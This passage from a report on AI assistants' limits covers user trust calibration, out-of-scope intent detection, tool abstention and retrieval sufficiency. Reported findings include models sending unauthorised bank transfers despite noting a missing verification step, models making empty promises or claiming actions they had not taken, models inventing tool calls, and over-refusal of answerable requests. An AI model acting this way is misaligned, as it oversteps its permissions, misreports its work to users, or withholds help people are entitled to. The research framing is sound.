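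To see whether this happens with real models, the study compared eight of them on a score that is higher when people expect right answers and doubt wrong ones. Wrong answers count for more when mistakes do more harm. For a user who relies on a model when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who requires 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

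This evidence is weaker than the calculus example might suggest. The scores at 99% are very close together, and they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that the trained model predicted. More importantly, the researchers adjusted the score for how many questions each model got wrong. At the 99% threshold, the score therefore depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers, and making fewer mistakes doesn't improve GPT-4's score. The finding resembles a slightly higher rate of over-reliance, because people were a little less likely to expect GPT-4 to fail when it did. They might still meet fewer errors overall.

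Other experiments also suggest that people expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at others. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated the score of either another person or an AI system of similar accuracy. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points and the other person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI's scores to vary much less between subjects than a person's. Even at the end, participants who had seen the true scores after every set misjudged which subjects the AI was strong and weak in.

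*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that beliefs also carry over from one task to the next. Its 240 participants used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Someone who finished one task with an estimate of the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher than another participant's began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people moved their estimates only about half as far as probability theory prescribes, so an estimate that should have fallen from 70 to 60 typically fell to about 65.

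Success at one task can be some evidence of ability at another, so the researchers seem too strict in treating any carry-over between tasks as irrational. But carry-over also means that participants' estimates for Welsh questions will partly reflect whatever came before them, so testers should vary the order of categories between participants.

An assistant's limits may not have to fall where people expect them. Anthis and colleagues predicted that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the difference in bids was not significant. They suggest that part of what matters is how clearly users can see the limit. People generally aren't confused that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that a model can be very good on average and still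 hard to use if people can't work out where it is unreliable.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

The wording of a reply might warn the user that it is wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people, who each judged 40 answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and compared with the participants' estimates.

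They used two measures that would also suit a company's test. *Expected calibration error* groups the answers by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a user gives 50 answers a 90% chance of being right and another 50 a 60% chance, and 70% of the first group and 50% of the second are right. The differences are 20 and 10 points, so the error is 15 points.

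The other measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, a user who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

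The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates gave AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the usual explanations. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

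Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, and accuracy was only 50% to 63%, so people who expected an ordinary mix would have overestimated it. This doesn't explain the low AUC, because a user who is overconfident about every answer can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

A further experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave the answer and stated the model's confidence. Adding detail to every reply could therefore raise users' trust without helping them find the errors.

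Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers. Users who doubt an answer still need a better source, because doubt alone didn't help participants much. When they rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

Knowledge that lets people check the answer may help more. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people French recordings with machine translations into English. Participants could replace any sentence with a professional translation, losing points for each replacement, before another system used the passage to answer a question. Over 16 questions, people with fluent or intermediate French got better at choosing which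 sentences to replace, but those with only basic French did not and tended to ask for more replacements than they needed. Each group had only 13 to 18 people.

Participants noticed incomplete sentences most easily and had the most trouble with errors that depended on the topic. The fluent but wrong Hindi replies in the Stanford audit would probably be hard to catch too.

### How users think the assistant works

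Users' estimates and decisions show that they are mistaken about what an assistant covers, and interviews can help explain why. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they carried out four searches, including finding a substitute ingredient and identifying a mushroom. Each search used a different version of a chat assistant. The plainest version showed only the reply, and later ones added sources, the search terms the assistant had used and a note on whether the sources supported the reply.

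Most participants could explain in general terms that a model learns from a large body of text, but few could use this to explain a particular answer. One said that the system calculates the probability of the next word, then described it as looking up resources in a database. Someone who thinks of the assistant as a database may well expect it to return nothing when it has no entry.

Participants liked the sources and often opened them. Yet most did not conclude from them that the assistant had searched the web, partly because they had seen other chatbots invent links. Only three did, and they already knew that assistants could search. A company that relies on links to show where an answer came from should ask its test participants what they think the links mean.

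Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.0 for the plainest version, then 4.6, 3.4 and 4.3 as the assistant showed more. Degachi and colleagues suggest that showing more may have made users more aware of errors. But everyone used the versions in the same order, so growing impatience could also have lowered satisfaction. The participants were also young, highly educated and mostly from design and computer science.

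Many of these users distrusted chatbots and checked answers elsewhere, whereas the other studies found overconfidence. Some of the difference probably comes from the setting. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the short answers, while Degachi and colleagues let people use other search tools, as they would at home.

### What experience might teach

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show what someone learns about an assistant over a year. Regular users may discover that it is bad at refunds and stop asking about them. A test on newcomers would then overstate the harm from hidden limits.

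People learn from experience only if they find out when they were wrong. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every trial, and Han and colleagues' participants could see from their points when a bad translation had hurt their results. The woman who asked about the village organ may never learn that the assistant named the wrong builder. Programmers get better feedback, because faulty code often fails when they run it. Long use could therefore improve people's judgement on some tasks and leave it unchanged or worsen it on others.

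Some evidence suggests that users' judgment of an assistant can get worse with use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that after people used AI for simple tasks, they estimated the time it saved less accurately and went on to use it more. This finding is about speed, and beliefs about accuracy may change differently. Degachi and colleagues report that Luger and Sellen blamed voice assistants' poor transparency for users' failure to improve their understanding over time.

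The newer studies don't settle how experienced users treat today's best models. Morabito and colleagues used real models, but stronger ones have since been released, and Biswas and colleagues used scripted answers. Scripted experiments go out of date more slowly, because they measure how people respond to a given rate of errors. But the lowest error rate in either the Biswas or the Anthis experiment was 10%, and users of a more accurate assistant would see fewer errors to learn from.

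A company can fill part of this gap by repeating its test with the same customers after several months. Comparing long-standing customers with new ones is less reliable because people who had bad experiences may have left, so the company should try to include some who stopped using the assistant. It should also record which versions each person has used. Someone who found out last year that the assistant couldn't handle refunds may still not ask for one, even after the company has connected it to the payments system.

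## Detecting requests outside a declared scope

A bank's assistant handles a fixed set of tasks, such as reporting balances, moving money between accounts, blocking lost cards and explaining fees. Engineers call each of these an *intent*, meaning something a user wants done, and the software matches every message to an intent before it replies or acts. *Out-of-scope detection* identifies messages that fit none of these intents.

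Detecting requests outside a bank assistant's declared scope looks easier than finding the limit of what a model knows, because the bank wrote the list of requests the assistant handles. But customers can't see the list, so they will keep asking for things that aren't on it. If the detector misses such a request, the assistant answers a different question. For example, a customer who wants to dispute a gas bill may get instructions for disputing a card payment.

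### Four kinds of detector

A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into categories. A bank whose assistant recognises 150 intents can add a 151st category, "none of these", and train it on messages that the assistant doesn't serve. Finding those examples is difficult because a hundred messages can show fairly well how people ask for their balance but can't represent everything else that people might ask a bank.

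A threshold on the classifier's confidence can do without those examples. The classifier computes a score *z* for every intent and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the intents. The assistant goes ahead if the highest probability is at least, say, 0.9, and otherwise declines. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, they show only how much better one intent fits than the others. A question about the Bank of Japan's interest rate might get 0.95 for "interest rate on my account" because the other 149 intents fit even worse.

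Another detector flags a message if it lies too far from known in-scope examples. To measure distance, it uses a language model to turn each message into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar messages close together. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the known messages spread in each direction. A gap of three units is large in a direction where they vary by one unit, but small where they vary by ten.

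The newest approach is to give a large language model the list of intents and ask it to choose. A sample prompt in *Beyond the Known* (2024) includes the instruction "return the corresponding intent label, otherwise return unknown". Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, presented each intent as a tool and added one called "fallback", so that the model always had to pick a tool.

The wording of the prompt, much like a threshold, affects how many out-of-scope requests a model catches and how many false alarms it raises. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) found that asking four models outright whether a message was an outlier caught more of the unknown intents, while adding "If unsure, answer unknown" to an ordinary sorting task produced fewer false alarms. Detection also depends heavily on how many labels there are and how broad they are, according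 to Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*. A broad label such as "account help" could fit almost anything a customer writes.

### CLINC150

Until 2019, most public test sets for intent classifiers contained only messages that belonged to some intent, so nobody could use them to measure out-of-scope detection. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the set now known as CLINC150 to fill this gap. It has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 that fit no intent, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Paid online workers wrote the messages. Only about 69% of those written for the out-of-scope task were out of scope, and experts had to check them against all 150 intents.

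The researchers kept 1,000 of the out-of-scope messages for testing and measured *recall*, the share that a detector catches. BERT, then a leading language model for classification, put about 97% of in-scope messages under the right intent but caught 40% of the out-of-scope ones when it had an extra category for them. With a confidence threshold, it caught 52%. Thresholds were erratic for some other classifiers, one of which caught almost nothing when it had fewer training examples per intent. Running a separate in-or-out classifier before the main one didn't solve the problem either.

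Seven years later, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) repeated the test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model that was given only the list of intents.

| Detector | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra category, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra category, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
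| BERT, confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Rasa (a chatbot toolkit), extra category, 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, extra category, 250 examples | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, list of intents only | 89.2% | 85.6% |

Claude caught far more of the out-of-scope messages but made nearly three times as many errors on the in-scope ones. Larger models would probably do better on both counts. The table doesn't show how many of the assistant's refusals are mistakes, which the bank needs to know.

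### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are out of scope. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500. The bank therefore turns away 450 requests correctly and 475 wrongly. Just over half of its refusals are mistakes, because in-scope requests outnumber out-of-scope ones 19 to 1.

In general, if a share *π* of requests is out of scope, the detector catches a share *r* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of refusals that are correct is

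*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

This share is the detector's *precision*. Moving the threshold changes *r* and *f* together. The rates below are invented but typical of the trade-off.

| Threshold | Caught (*r*) | Wrongly flagged (*f*) | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Missed | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 95% | 12% | 475 | 1,140 | 25 | 71% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 50 | 51% |
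| Looser | 75% | 2% | 375 | 190 | 125 | 34% |
| Loosest | 60% | 1% | 300 | 95 | 200 | 24% |

Switching from the original threshold to the looser one prevents 285 wrong refusals but lets 75 more out-of-scope requests through. The change is worthwhile unless missing an out-of-scope request does almost four times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

Test sets can hide the problem because they contain so many out-of-scope messages. In the CLINC150 test set, 18% of messages are out of scope. On that set, the bank's original detector would correctly refuse 900 messages and wrongly refuse 225, so only one refusal in five would be a mistake.

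In the 2026 comparison, the scores that Rodrigues and Vas report imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 3.5% of in-scope messages and RoBERTa about 0.2%. At those rates, Claude would catch 428 of the bank's 500 out-of-scope requests but wrongly turn away about 330 customers. RoBERTa would catch about 290 and wrongly turn away about 23. A bank that mainly wants to avoid wrong refusals might well choose RoBERTa, the older technology.

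Larson and colleagues reported recall because they considered wrong refusals less serious than undetected out-of-scope requests. A customer who is wrongly refused can try again, whereas an undetected request gets a completely wrong reply. That is reasonable if the customer does try again, but after one refusal a bank's customers may stop asking for things the assistant can do, as users of the PLANES database system did.

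### Sending only the doubtful cases to a language model

Running a large model on every message also takes time and money. In tests by Rodrigues and Vas, RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per message on a local machine, while Claude typically took about a second and cost 25 cents per thousand messages. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the large model only when a small classifier's prediction seems uncertain.

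The researchers' classifier first picks an intent. A second program then tries to reconstruct the message's embedding from typical training messages, and a poor reconstruction counts as uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a language model with 8 billion parameters receives descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either picks one or answers that the message is out of scope. The researchers trained this model without any out-of-scope messages. They paired in-scope messages with three wrong intents and labelled each pairing "out of scope", which taught the model to reject a list that doesn't contain the right intent.

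In a test on 6,492 real messages from a deployed assistant with 42 intents, the system reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.857 with a mid-range threshold. Sending every message to the trained language model took more computing but did not improve the score, which was 0.850. An untrained version of the model did worse the more messages it received.

Out-of-scope detection remained the weak part. When every message went to the trained model, it caught 70% of the out-of-scope messages, but its precision was 0.51, so about half of the messages it refused were in scope. The invented figures for the bank are therefore not unusually pessimistic.

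Language models and small classifiers are still worth combining because, as Grote and colleagues found, they tend to fail on the same in-scope messages but largely on different out-of-scope ones. A router provides only part of this benefit, because messages that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence never reach the language model.

### Setting a limit on wrong refusals

A bank may want to promise that its assistant will wrongly refuse no more than 5% of in-scope requests. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing the threshold to meet this limit, using only ranking.

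The bank sets aside 99 in-scope messages that it didn't use for training. The detector scores each one by how foreign it looks, and the bank sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. When a new in-scope message arrives from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a wrong refusal is at most 5%. With *M* messages and a permitted wrong-refusal rate *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (*M* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

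This guarantee holds for any detector, good or bad, which is also its weakness, since a program that refused 5% of messages at random would meet it too. In the bank's example, the method limits wrong refusals to about 475 but doesn't ensure that the detector catches any of the 500 out-of-scope requests.

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a message. They train a simple detector on each layer, using both in-scope and out-of-scope examples, and keep the layer that best separates the two. They set the threshold using only in-scope messages. The assistant can then decline before it writes anything.

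The detectors were compared on the model Llama 2, with each one adjusted to catch 95% of the out-of-scope messages. In the two CLINC150 tests, the new detector wrongly refused no in-scope messages, while a threshold on the model's highest output probability wrongly refused 50% and 41%. Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 closely related intents, was harder, and the new detector wrongly refused 18% of its in-scope messages.

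In another of their experiments on Banking77, with 38 intents in scope, 39 out of scope and a conformal threshold, a detector of the same simple type caught only 4% of the out-of-scope messages. The threshold can't fully explain this, because the detector's AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.96 in the Llama 2 comparison. For the bank, a 4% catch rate would mean 20 correct refusals and up to 475 wrong ones, and the conformal guarantee would still hold.

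The promise also depends on new messages resembling those used to set the threshold. Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 in-scope bank questions without changing what they asked for. A detector using Mahalanobis distance rejected nearly all of them because the phrasing was unfamiliar. A detector could likewise reject in-scope questions from customers who dictate their messages or write in a second language. A bank should therefore set the threshold using messages from all the groups it serves, check each group's refusal rate separately, and do both again when it opens a new channel.

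### Promises that no tool can keep

A request can match an intent and still need an action that the assistant can't take, as with the railway refund. In current systems, the model acts by *calling a tool*, which means writing a structured instruction that other software carries out. The developer supplies a list of available tools. When none of them fits the request, the model should decline, but it may instead call a tool that doesn't exist or answer as if it had used one.

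*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests models on requests just outside what a tool offers, such as asking for a student's grades when the tool holds only general student records. When given no tools, GPT-4o still made up a tool call 26% of the time. This figure is rough because the GPT models were tested on only 18 such questions, but several smaller models did worse on a larger set.

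After ordinary training on examples from the new test, a model with 4 billion parameters invented tools in 4% of cases, down from 16%, but its accuracy on requests it could serve fell from 58% to 52%. Training it to prefer good replies over bad ones reduced the rate of invented tools to 2% and lowered accuracy less. A larger model improved on both measures.

Newer models handle missing tools better, though unevenly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, such as whether a necessary tool was present. A model passed a pair only if it acted in one case and held back in the other. Missing tools were the easiest of the eight categories, with an average pass rate of 67%, but scores ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

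Some models acted before admitting the problem. In a simulated bank, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that the tool for verifying transfers was missing, then sent unauthorised transfers of $500 anyway. An honest explanation afterwards doesn't reverse a transfer. The bank can prevent these transfers without relying on the model by building the transfer tool so that it won't run without a completed check.

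An assistant can also mislead a customer without calling any tool. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied replies such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from assistants that run only when the user writes. They sent 293 requests for services such as reminders, alerts and callbacks to four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about their own limits, the models made impossible promises in 37% of replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in another 9%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4%.

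These rates need some adjustment because the researchers wrote more than half of the requests from templates. The small models failed 26% of the time on requests taken from real voice commands. The automatic checker also raised some false alarms, and without them the combined failure rate would be at least 31.5% instead of 46%. The checker was GPT-6.1 Sol, so it graded its own replies.

Whether an assistant can keep a promise depends on which tools it has, so a rule-based checker can often detect empty promises without estimating the model's confidence. Tang and colleagues used such a checker as one of three remedies. The table gives the changes for the small models in percentage points.

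| Remedy | Failures with no tools (46% before) | Failures with a scheduling tool (15% before) | Over-refusal with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the assistant can't do between messages | −21 | 0 | +2 |
| Also instruct it to call the right tool or decline | −41 | −4 | +9 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −43 | −13 | +1 |

Checking replies works best but adds a step to every conversation. It also can't make the model carry out a request, such as setting a reminder. A customer whose bank has a scheduling tool may get an honest refusal even though the assistant could have set the reminder.

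### Near misses, mixed requests and old lists

Out-of-scope requests cause the most trouble when they resemble in-scope ones. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also reports that detection is much harder when the two share a style and differ only in fine points of meaning. A bank's assistant for personal loans will probably recognise that a request for a lasagne recipe is out of scope, but it may treat a question about a business loan as one about a personal loan.

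Sali and Toraman tested out-of-scope detection by taking existing sets of intents and declaring half of each out of scope. On Banking77, a classifier with a threshold caught 42.5% of the excluded messages. GPT-4o, given the remaining intents with up to 45 examples of each, caught 54%. The best results came from having the classifier propose an intent and GPT-4o check it against examples. With a prompt that told GPT-4o to be sceptical, this method caught 84%, but it scored about three points lower on in-scope messages than with a neutral prompt. The same method caught 99% on CLINC150, where the intents are more distinct.

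A bank can run the same kind of test by removing some real intents from its list and counting how many of their messages the detector still accepts. It should then recalculate precision for its own traffic. Half of the intents in these tests were out of scope, which makes wrong refusals look rarer than they would be in practice.

The usual methods give each message a single label, which doesn't work when a message combines requests inside and outside the assistant's scope. A customer might write, "Block my card and tell me if my home insurance covers the theft." The assistant may ignore the insurance question if the detector labels this "block card", or leave a stolen card active if the label is "out of scope". The assistant should divide the message and check whether each part is in scope.

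*UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, grades an agent that lacks a necessary tool as correct if it does what it can and explains what it can't do. This approach works for the stolen card, but it is dangerous when the parts of a request depend on each other. In one task used by Liu and colleagues, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, and seven models cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Before doing part of a request, an assistant should check whether the customer would still want that part alone.

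The list of intents can also go out of date. Rodrigues and Vas split the CLINC150 intents into two halves, as if they belonged to different apps. RoBERTa, trained on one half, scored 97% on that half and 0% on the other, because it could only output labels it had learned. Claude, given the relevant list each time, scored about 94% on both. Banks rarely replace their whole list at once, but the same problem occurs on a smaller scale whenever one launches a product without retraining the classifier.

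Using a language model avoids the retraining, but someone still has to update the list. If the bank closes a service and leaves it on the list, the detector will keep accepting requests for it. Generating the list automatically from the tools and services currently in operation removes most of this risk.

A rise in refusals can show that the list needs attention. Li and colleagues describe a running test that a bank could adapt. Suppose the assistant normally refuses up to 10% of messages and the bank wants to know if this has risen to around 20%. The bank starts a counter at 1, doubles it after every refusal and multiplies it by 8/9 after every acceptance. As long as the chance of a refusal stays at or below 10%, the counter has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the bank checks it. If the rate has doubled, the counter will usually reach 100 after about a hundred messages.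 Somebody then has to read the refused messages to find out whether customers have started asking for something new or the detector has begun rejecting requests that it used to accept.

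## Limiting an assistant to the questions its sources can answer

A bank's list of intents shows which tasks its assistant should handle, but a request can match an intent and still have no answer in the bank's records. A maker can set a narrower limit by allowing only answers from a particular database or document collection. Software can then look for the answer there before the assistant replies, and the assistant can decline if nothing is found.

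An assistant can be more certain that an answer is missing from some sources than from others. A database stores its facts in named columns, so a program can establish that no column holds, for example, a theatre's seating capacity. Documents have no such columns, so a person or a model has to judge whether a passage answers the question or only discusses the same subject.

### Matching a request to a list of questions

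Wu proposes structural abstention for databases. Its central rule is that a language model may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. Wu led development of such a system at Apple, and sales staff used it for about two years. Its core was a list of a few thousand question templates with gaps for details such as a product, a city or a date. Somebody who knew the database wrote each template and specified which table to use and how to add up the figures.

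In Wu's example, a sales manager types only "sales". No template fits that word alone, so the system asks for more detail, and she adds "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton". A fixed component that uses no language model then finds a template whose blanks these details fill. Before it looks anything up, the system asks her to confirm that she means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" Once she agrees, ordinary code turns the question into a database query, runs it and returns the figure.

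Suppose she asks for phone sales across premium-tier and standard authorised stores together. Some stores belong to both classes. Say the first class sold 300 phones and the second 400, and the stores in both classes account for 150 of each total. Adding the two totals gives 700, but the stores sold only 550. No template covers the combination, so the system replies that she has named two classes and asks her to take one at a time. A model that wrote its own query might return either total, and she couldn't tell which. Wu thinks the request has no correct answer. That seems too strong, since counting each store once is a reasonable reading and somebody could write a template for it, but the system has to decline until somebody does.

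Asking the user for more detail doesn't always help. The manager might ask why phone sales fell in Riverton, when the database holds sales figures but no reasons for them. If a few clarifying questions produce no match, the system stops asking and suggests the nearest questions it can answer, perhaps about phone sales in Riverton last week or the number of visitors to stores there, so that she learns what it can tell her.

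The idea is older than language models. Wu traces it to Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, who in 2003 defined a class of "semantically tractable" questions that a system could be guaranteed to answer correctly. Their system refused all other questions. They used a general criterion to decide which questions to accept, while Wu used a list.

### What the confirmation has to catch

Wu argues that the errors left in such a system are mostly refusals, which users can see. A badly written template is an exception, because it gives a wrong figure to everyone who asks the question it covers. Correcting the template once fixes the error for everyone.

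Users have to catch other mistakes by reading the confirmation. The system chose templates partly by how similar they were to the user's sentence, so it could choose the wrong one. It also filled in missing details from each user's history. Someone who usually asks about Riverton and types "phone sales yesterday" might get Riverton's sales when she wanted the national total. Chatbots in the news audits made a similar substitution when they answered from a different source. She can spot the error only if the confirmation names the city and she reads it. The design also lets a model phrase the final reply, and a model can miscopy a number, so keeping Wu's rule requires ordinary code to insert the figure.

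The paper gives no performance figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how well this worked. Wu regrets not measuring what share of requests ended in an answer, a further question or a list of alternatives. Wu also didn't test the paper's central claim, that users notice errors more often than they would with a system that writes its own queries. By the end of Wu's involvement, the company was moving to a model that searched for the right names and dates and then wrote the query itself, though the database still did the arithmetic. The new system could answer questions that nobody had written a template for, but it could also get them wrong without any visible sign.

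For Wu, a fixed list is worth its limitations when users can't check the query, the same few kinds of question recur, and a wrong figure does more harm than a refusal. An analyst who reads database queries fluently and asks something new each time would do better with a model that writes the queries.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) offers a quantitative way to make this choice. It tests systems that turn questions into database queries on flights, university courses, hospital records and a mix of other subjects. The databases could answer only half the questions. The rest asked about missing columns, needed outside knowledge or called for work a query can't do, such as finding which features influence attendance.

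When a database lacks the column needed to answer a question but has a similar one, the resulting error is hard to see. One question was for the average "attendance capacity" of all the shows in a database that recorded attendance but not capacity. The system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4, even though GPT-4o had checked both the question and the query.

The test gives one point for a right answer and one for declining an unanswerable question. Declining an answerable question scores nothing. A wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question, costs *c* points. The score is therefore

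(*R* + *D* − *cW*) / *N*,

where *R* is the number of right answers, *D* the number of unanswerable questions declined, *W* the number of wrong answers of either kind and *N* the number of questions. A hospital would choose a higher *c* than somebody exploring data for fun.

The table shows the score for two invented systems and for one that declines every question. Each system receives 100 questions, and the database can answer 80 of them.

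| System | Right (*R*) | Wrong (*W*) | Unanswerable and declined (*D*) | Needlessly declined | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of questions | 50 | 1 | 20 | 29 | 70% | 69% | 60% |
| Model writes the query | 72 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 84% | 68% | −76% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The fixed list scores higher once a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good. But the score doesn't penalize needless refusals, which do harm if they lead users to stop asking, as happened with early database interfaces. If each needless refusal lost half a point, the fixed list would score higher only when *c* was above about 1.9.

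A strict penalty can also reward a system that hardly answers anything. On the flight questions, GPT-4o screened out questions that looked unanswerable, and GPT-3.5 wrote queries for the rest. This combination scored 88.9% with no penalty and −2.5% when *c* was 10. When GPT-4o also checked each finished query, the system scored 54.5% with no penalty and 51.4% when *c* was 10, which was the best score on these questions at that penalty. Declining everything would have scored 50%. On answerable questions alone, Lee and colleagues' results show that the extra check cut wrong answers from about 17% to under 1%, but also cut right answers from 79% to 9%. Current models would do much better, but a company using this score should still report how many answerable questions its assistant declines.

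### Checking whether documents are sufficient

Most assistants draw on documents, and nobody can list every question those documents can answer. A system can instead retrieve passages for a question and check whether they are enough to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain the information needed to construct a plausible answer to the question.

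Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient passages. Their example question claims that the "404" web error is named after a room and asks which laboratory the room was in. A passage that defines the error as a missing page is relevant, but only one that mentions CERN is sufficient. A passage can also be insufficient because it is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

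The check needs only the question and the passages, so a system can run it before replying. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 examples, many of them deliberately difficult, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched 93% of the labels. With so few examples, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

The definition doesn't require the passages to be true. An old page that names Francis counts as sufficient for the question "Who is the Pope?", so an assistant could pass the check and still give the broadcasters' testers the wrong name. Makers need to check separately whether a document is up to date.

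An assistant that declines whenever its passages fall short would also withhold many right answers. In the tests, leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Sometimes they could answer without the passages, or the passages lacked only one link, and on yes-or-no questions they could guess. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's estimate of its own confidence. For some models, the share of given answers that were right was 2% to 10% higher than with confidence alone. On one set of questions, the check made no improvement for one model.

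A company that promises answers only from its documents may still prefer the strict rule. If the model answers from memory, a user can't check the answer against the documents, even when it is right.

### Passages that nearly answer the question

Adding documents can make a model answer when it should decline. According to Rashtchian and Juan, Google's small model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Some of that increase may be due to harder questions, because documents are more likely to be insufficient for them.

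Joren and colleagues also report that models decline less often overall when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without them and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. These figures include questions that the documents did answer, where declining less often is an improvement, so the drop alone doesn't show that retrieval makes models more likely to answer when they should decline.

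A newer test, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), separates questions a source can answer from those it cannot. It tested 27 models using the *Minecraft* Wiki, an online reference work about a video game, as it stood on 31 March 2025. The wiki could answer 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about features documented later. On those 300, models correctly acknowledged that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without documents and 56.4% of the time with five retrieved passages. The passages helped the models recognise a gap, but the models still missed it nearly half the time.

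When models could request two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model had correctly declined a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the repeated searching or the larger number of passages caused the drop.

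Assistants recognise a gap much more easily when the documents are on a completely different subject. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), three models received five irrelevant documents with each question and recognised the gap in 94% to more than 99% of cases. A maker who tests an assistant only with irrelevant documents will therefore overestimate its ability to recognise a gap. A harder test is to remove only the passage that contains the answer and keep the passages around it.

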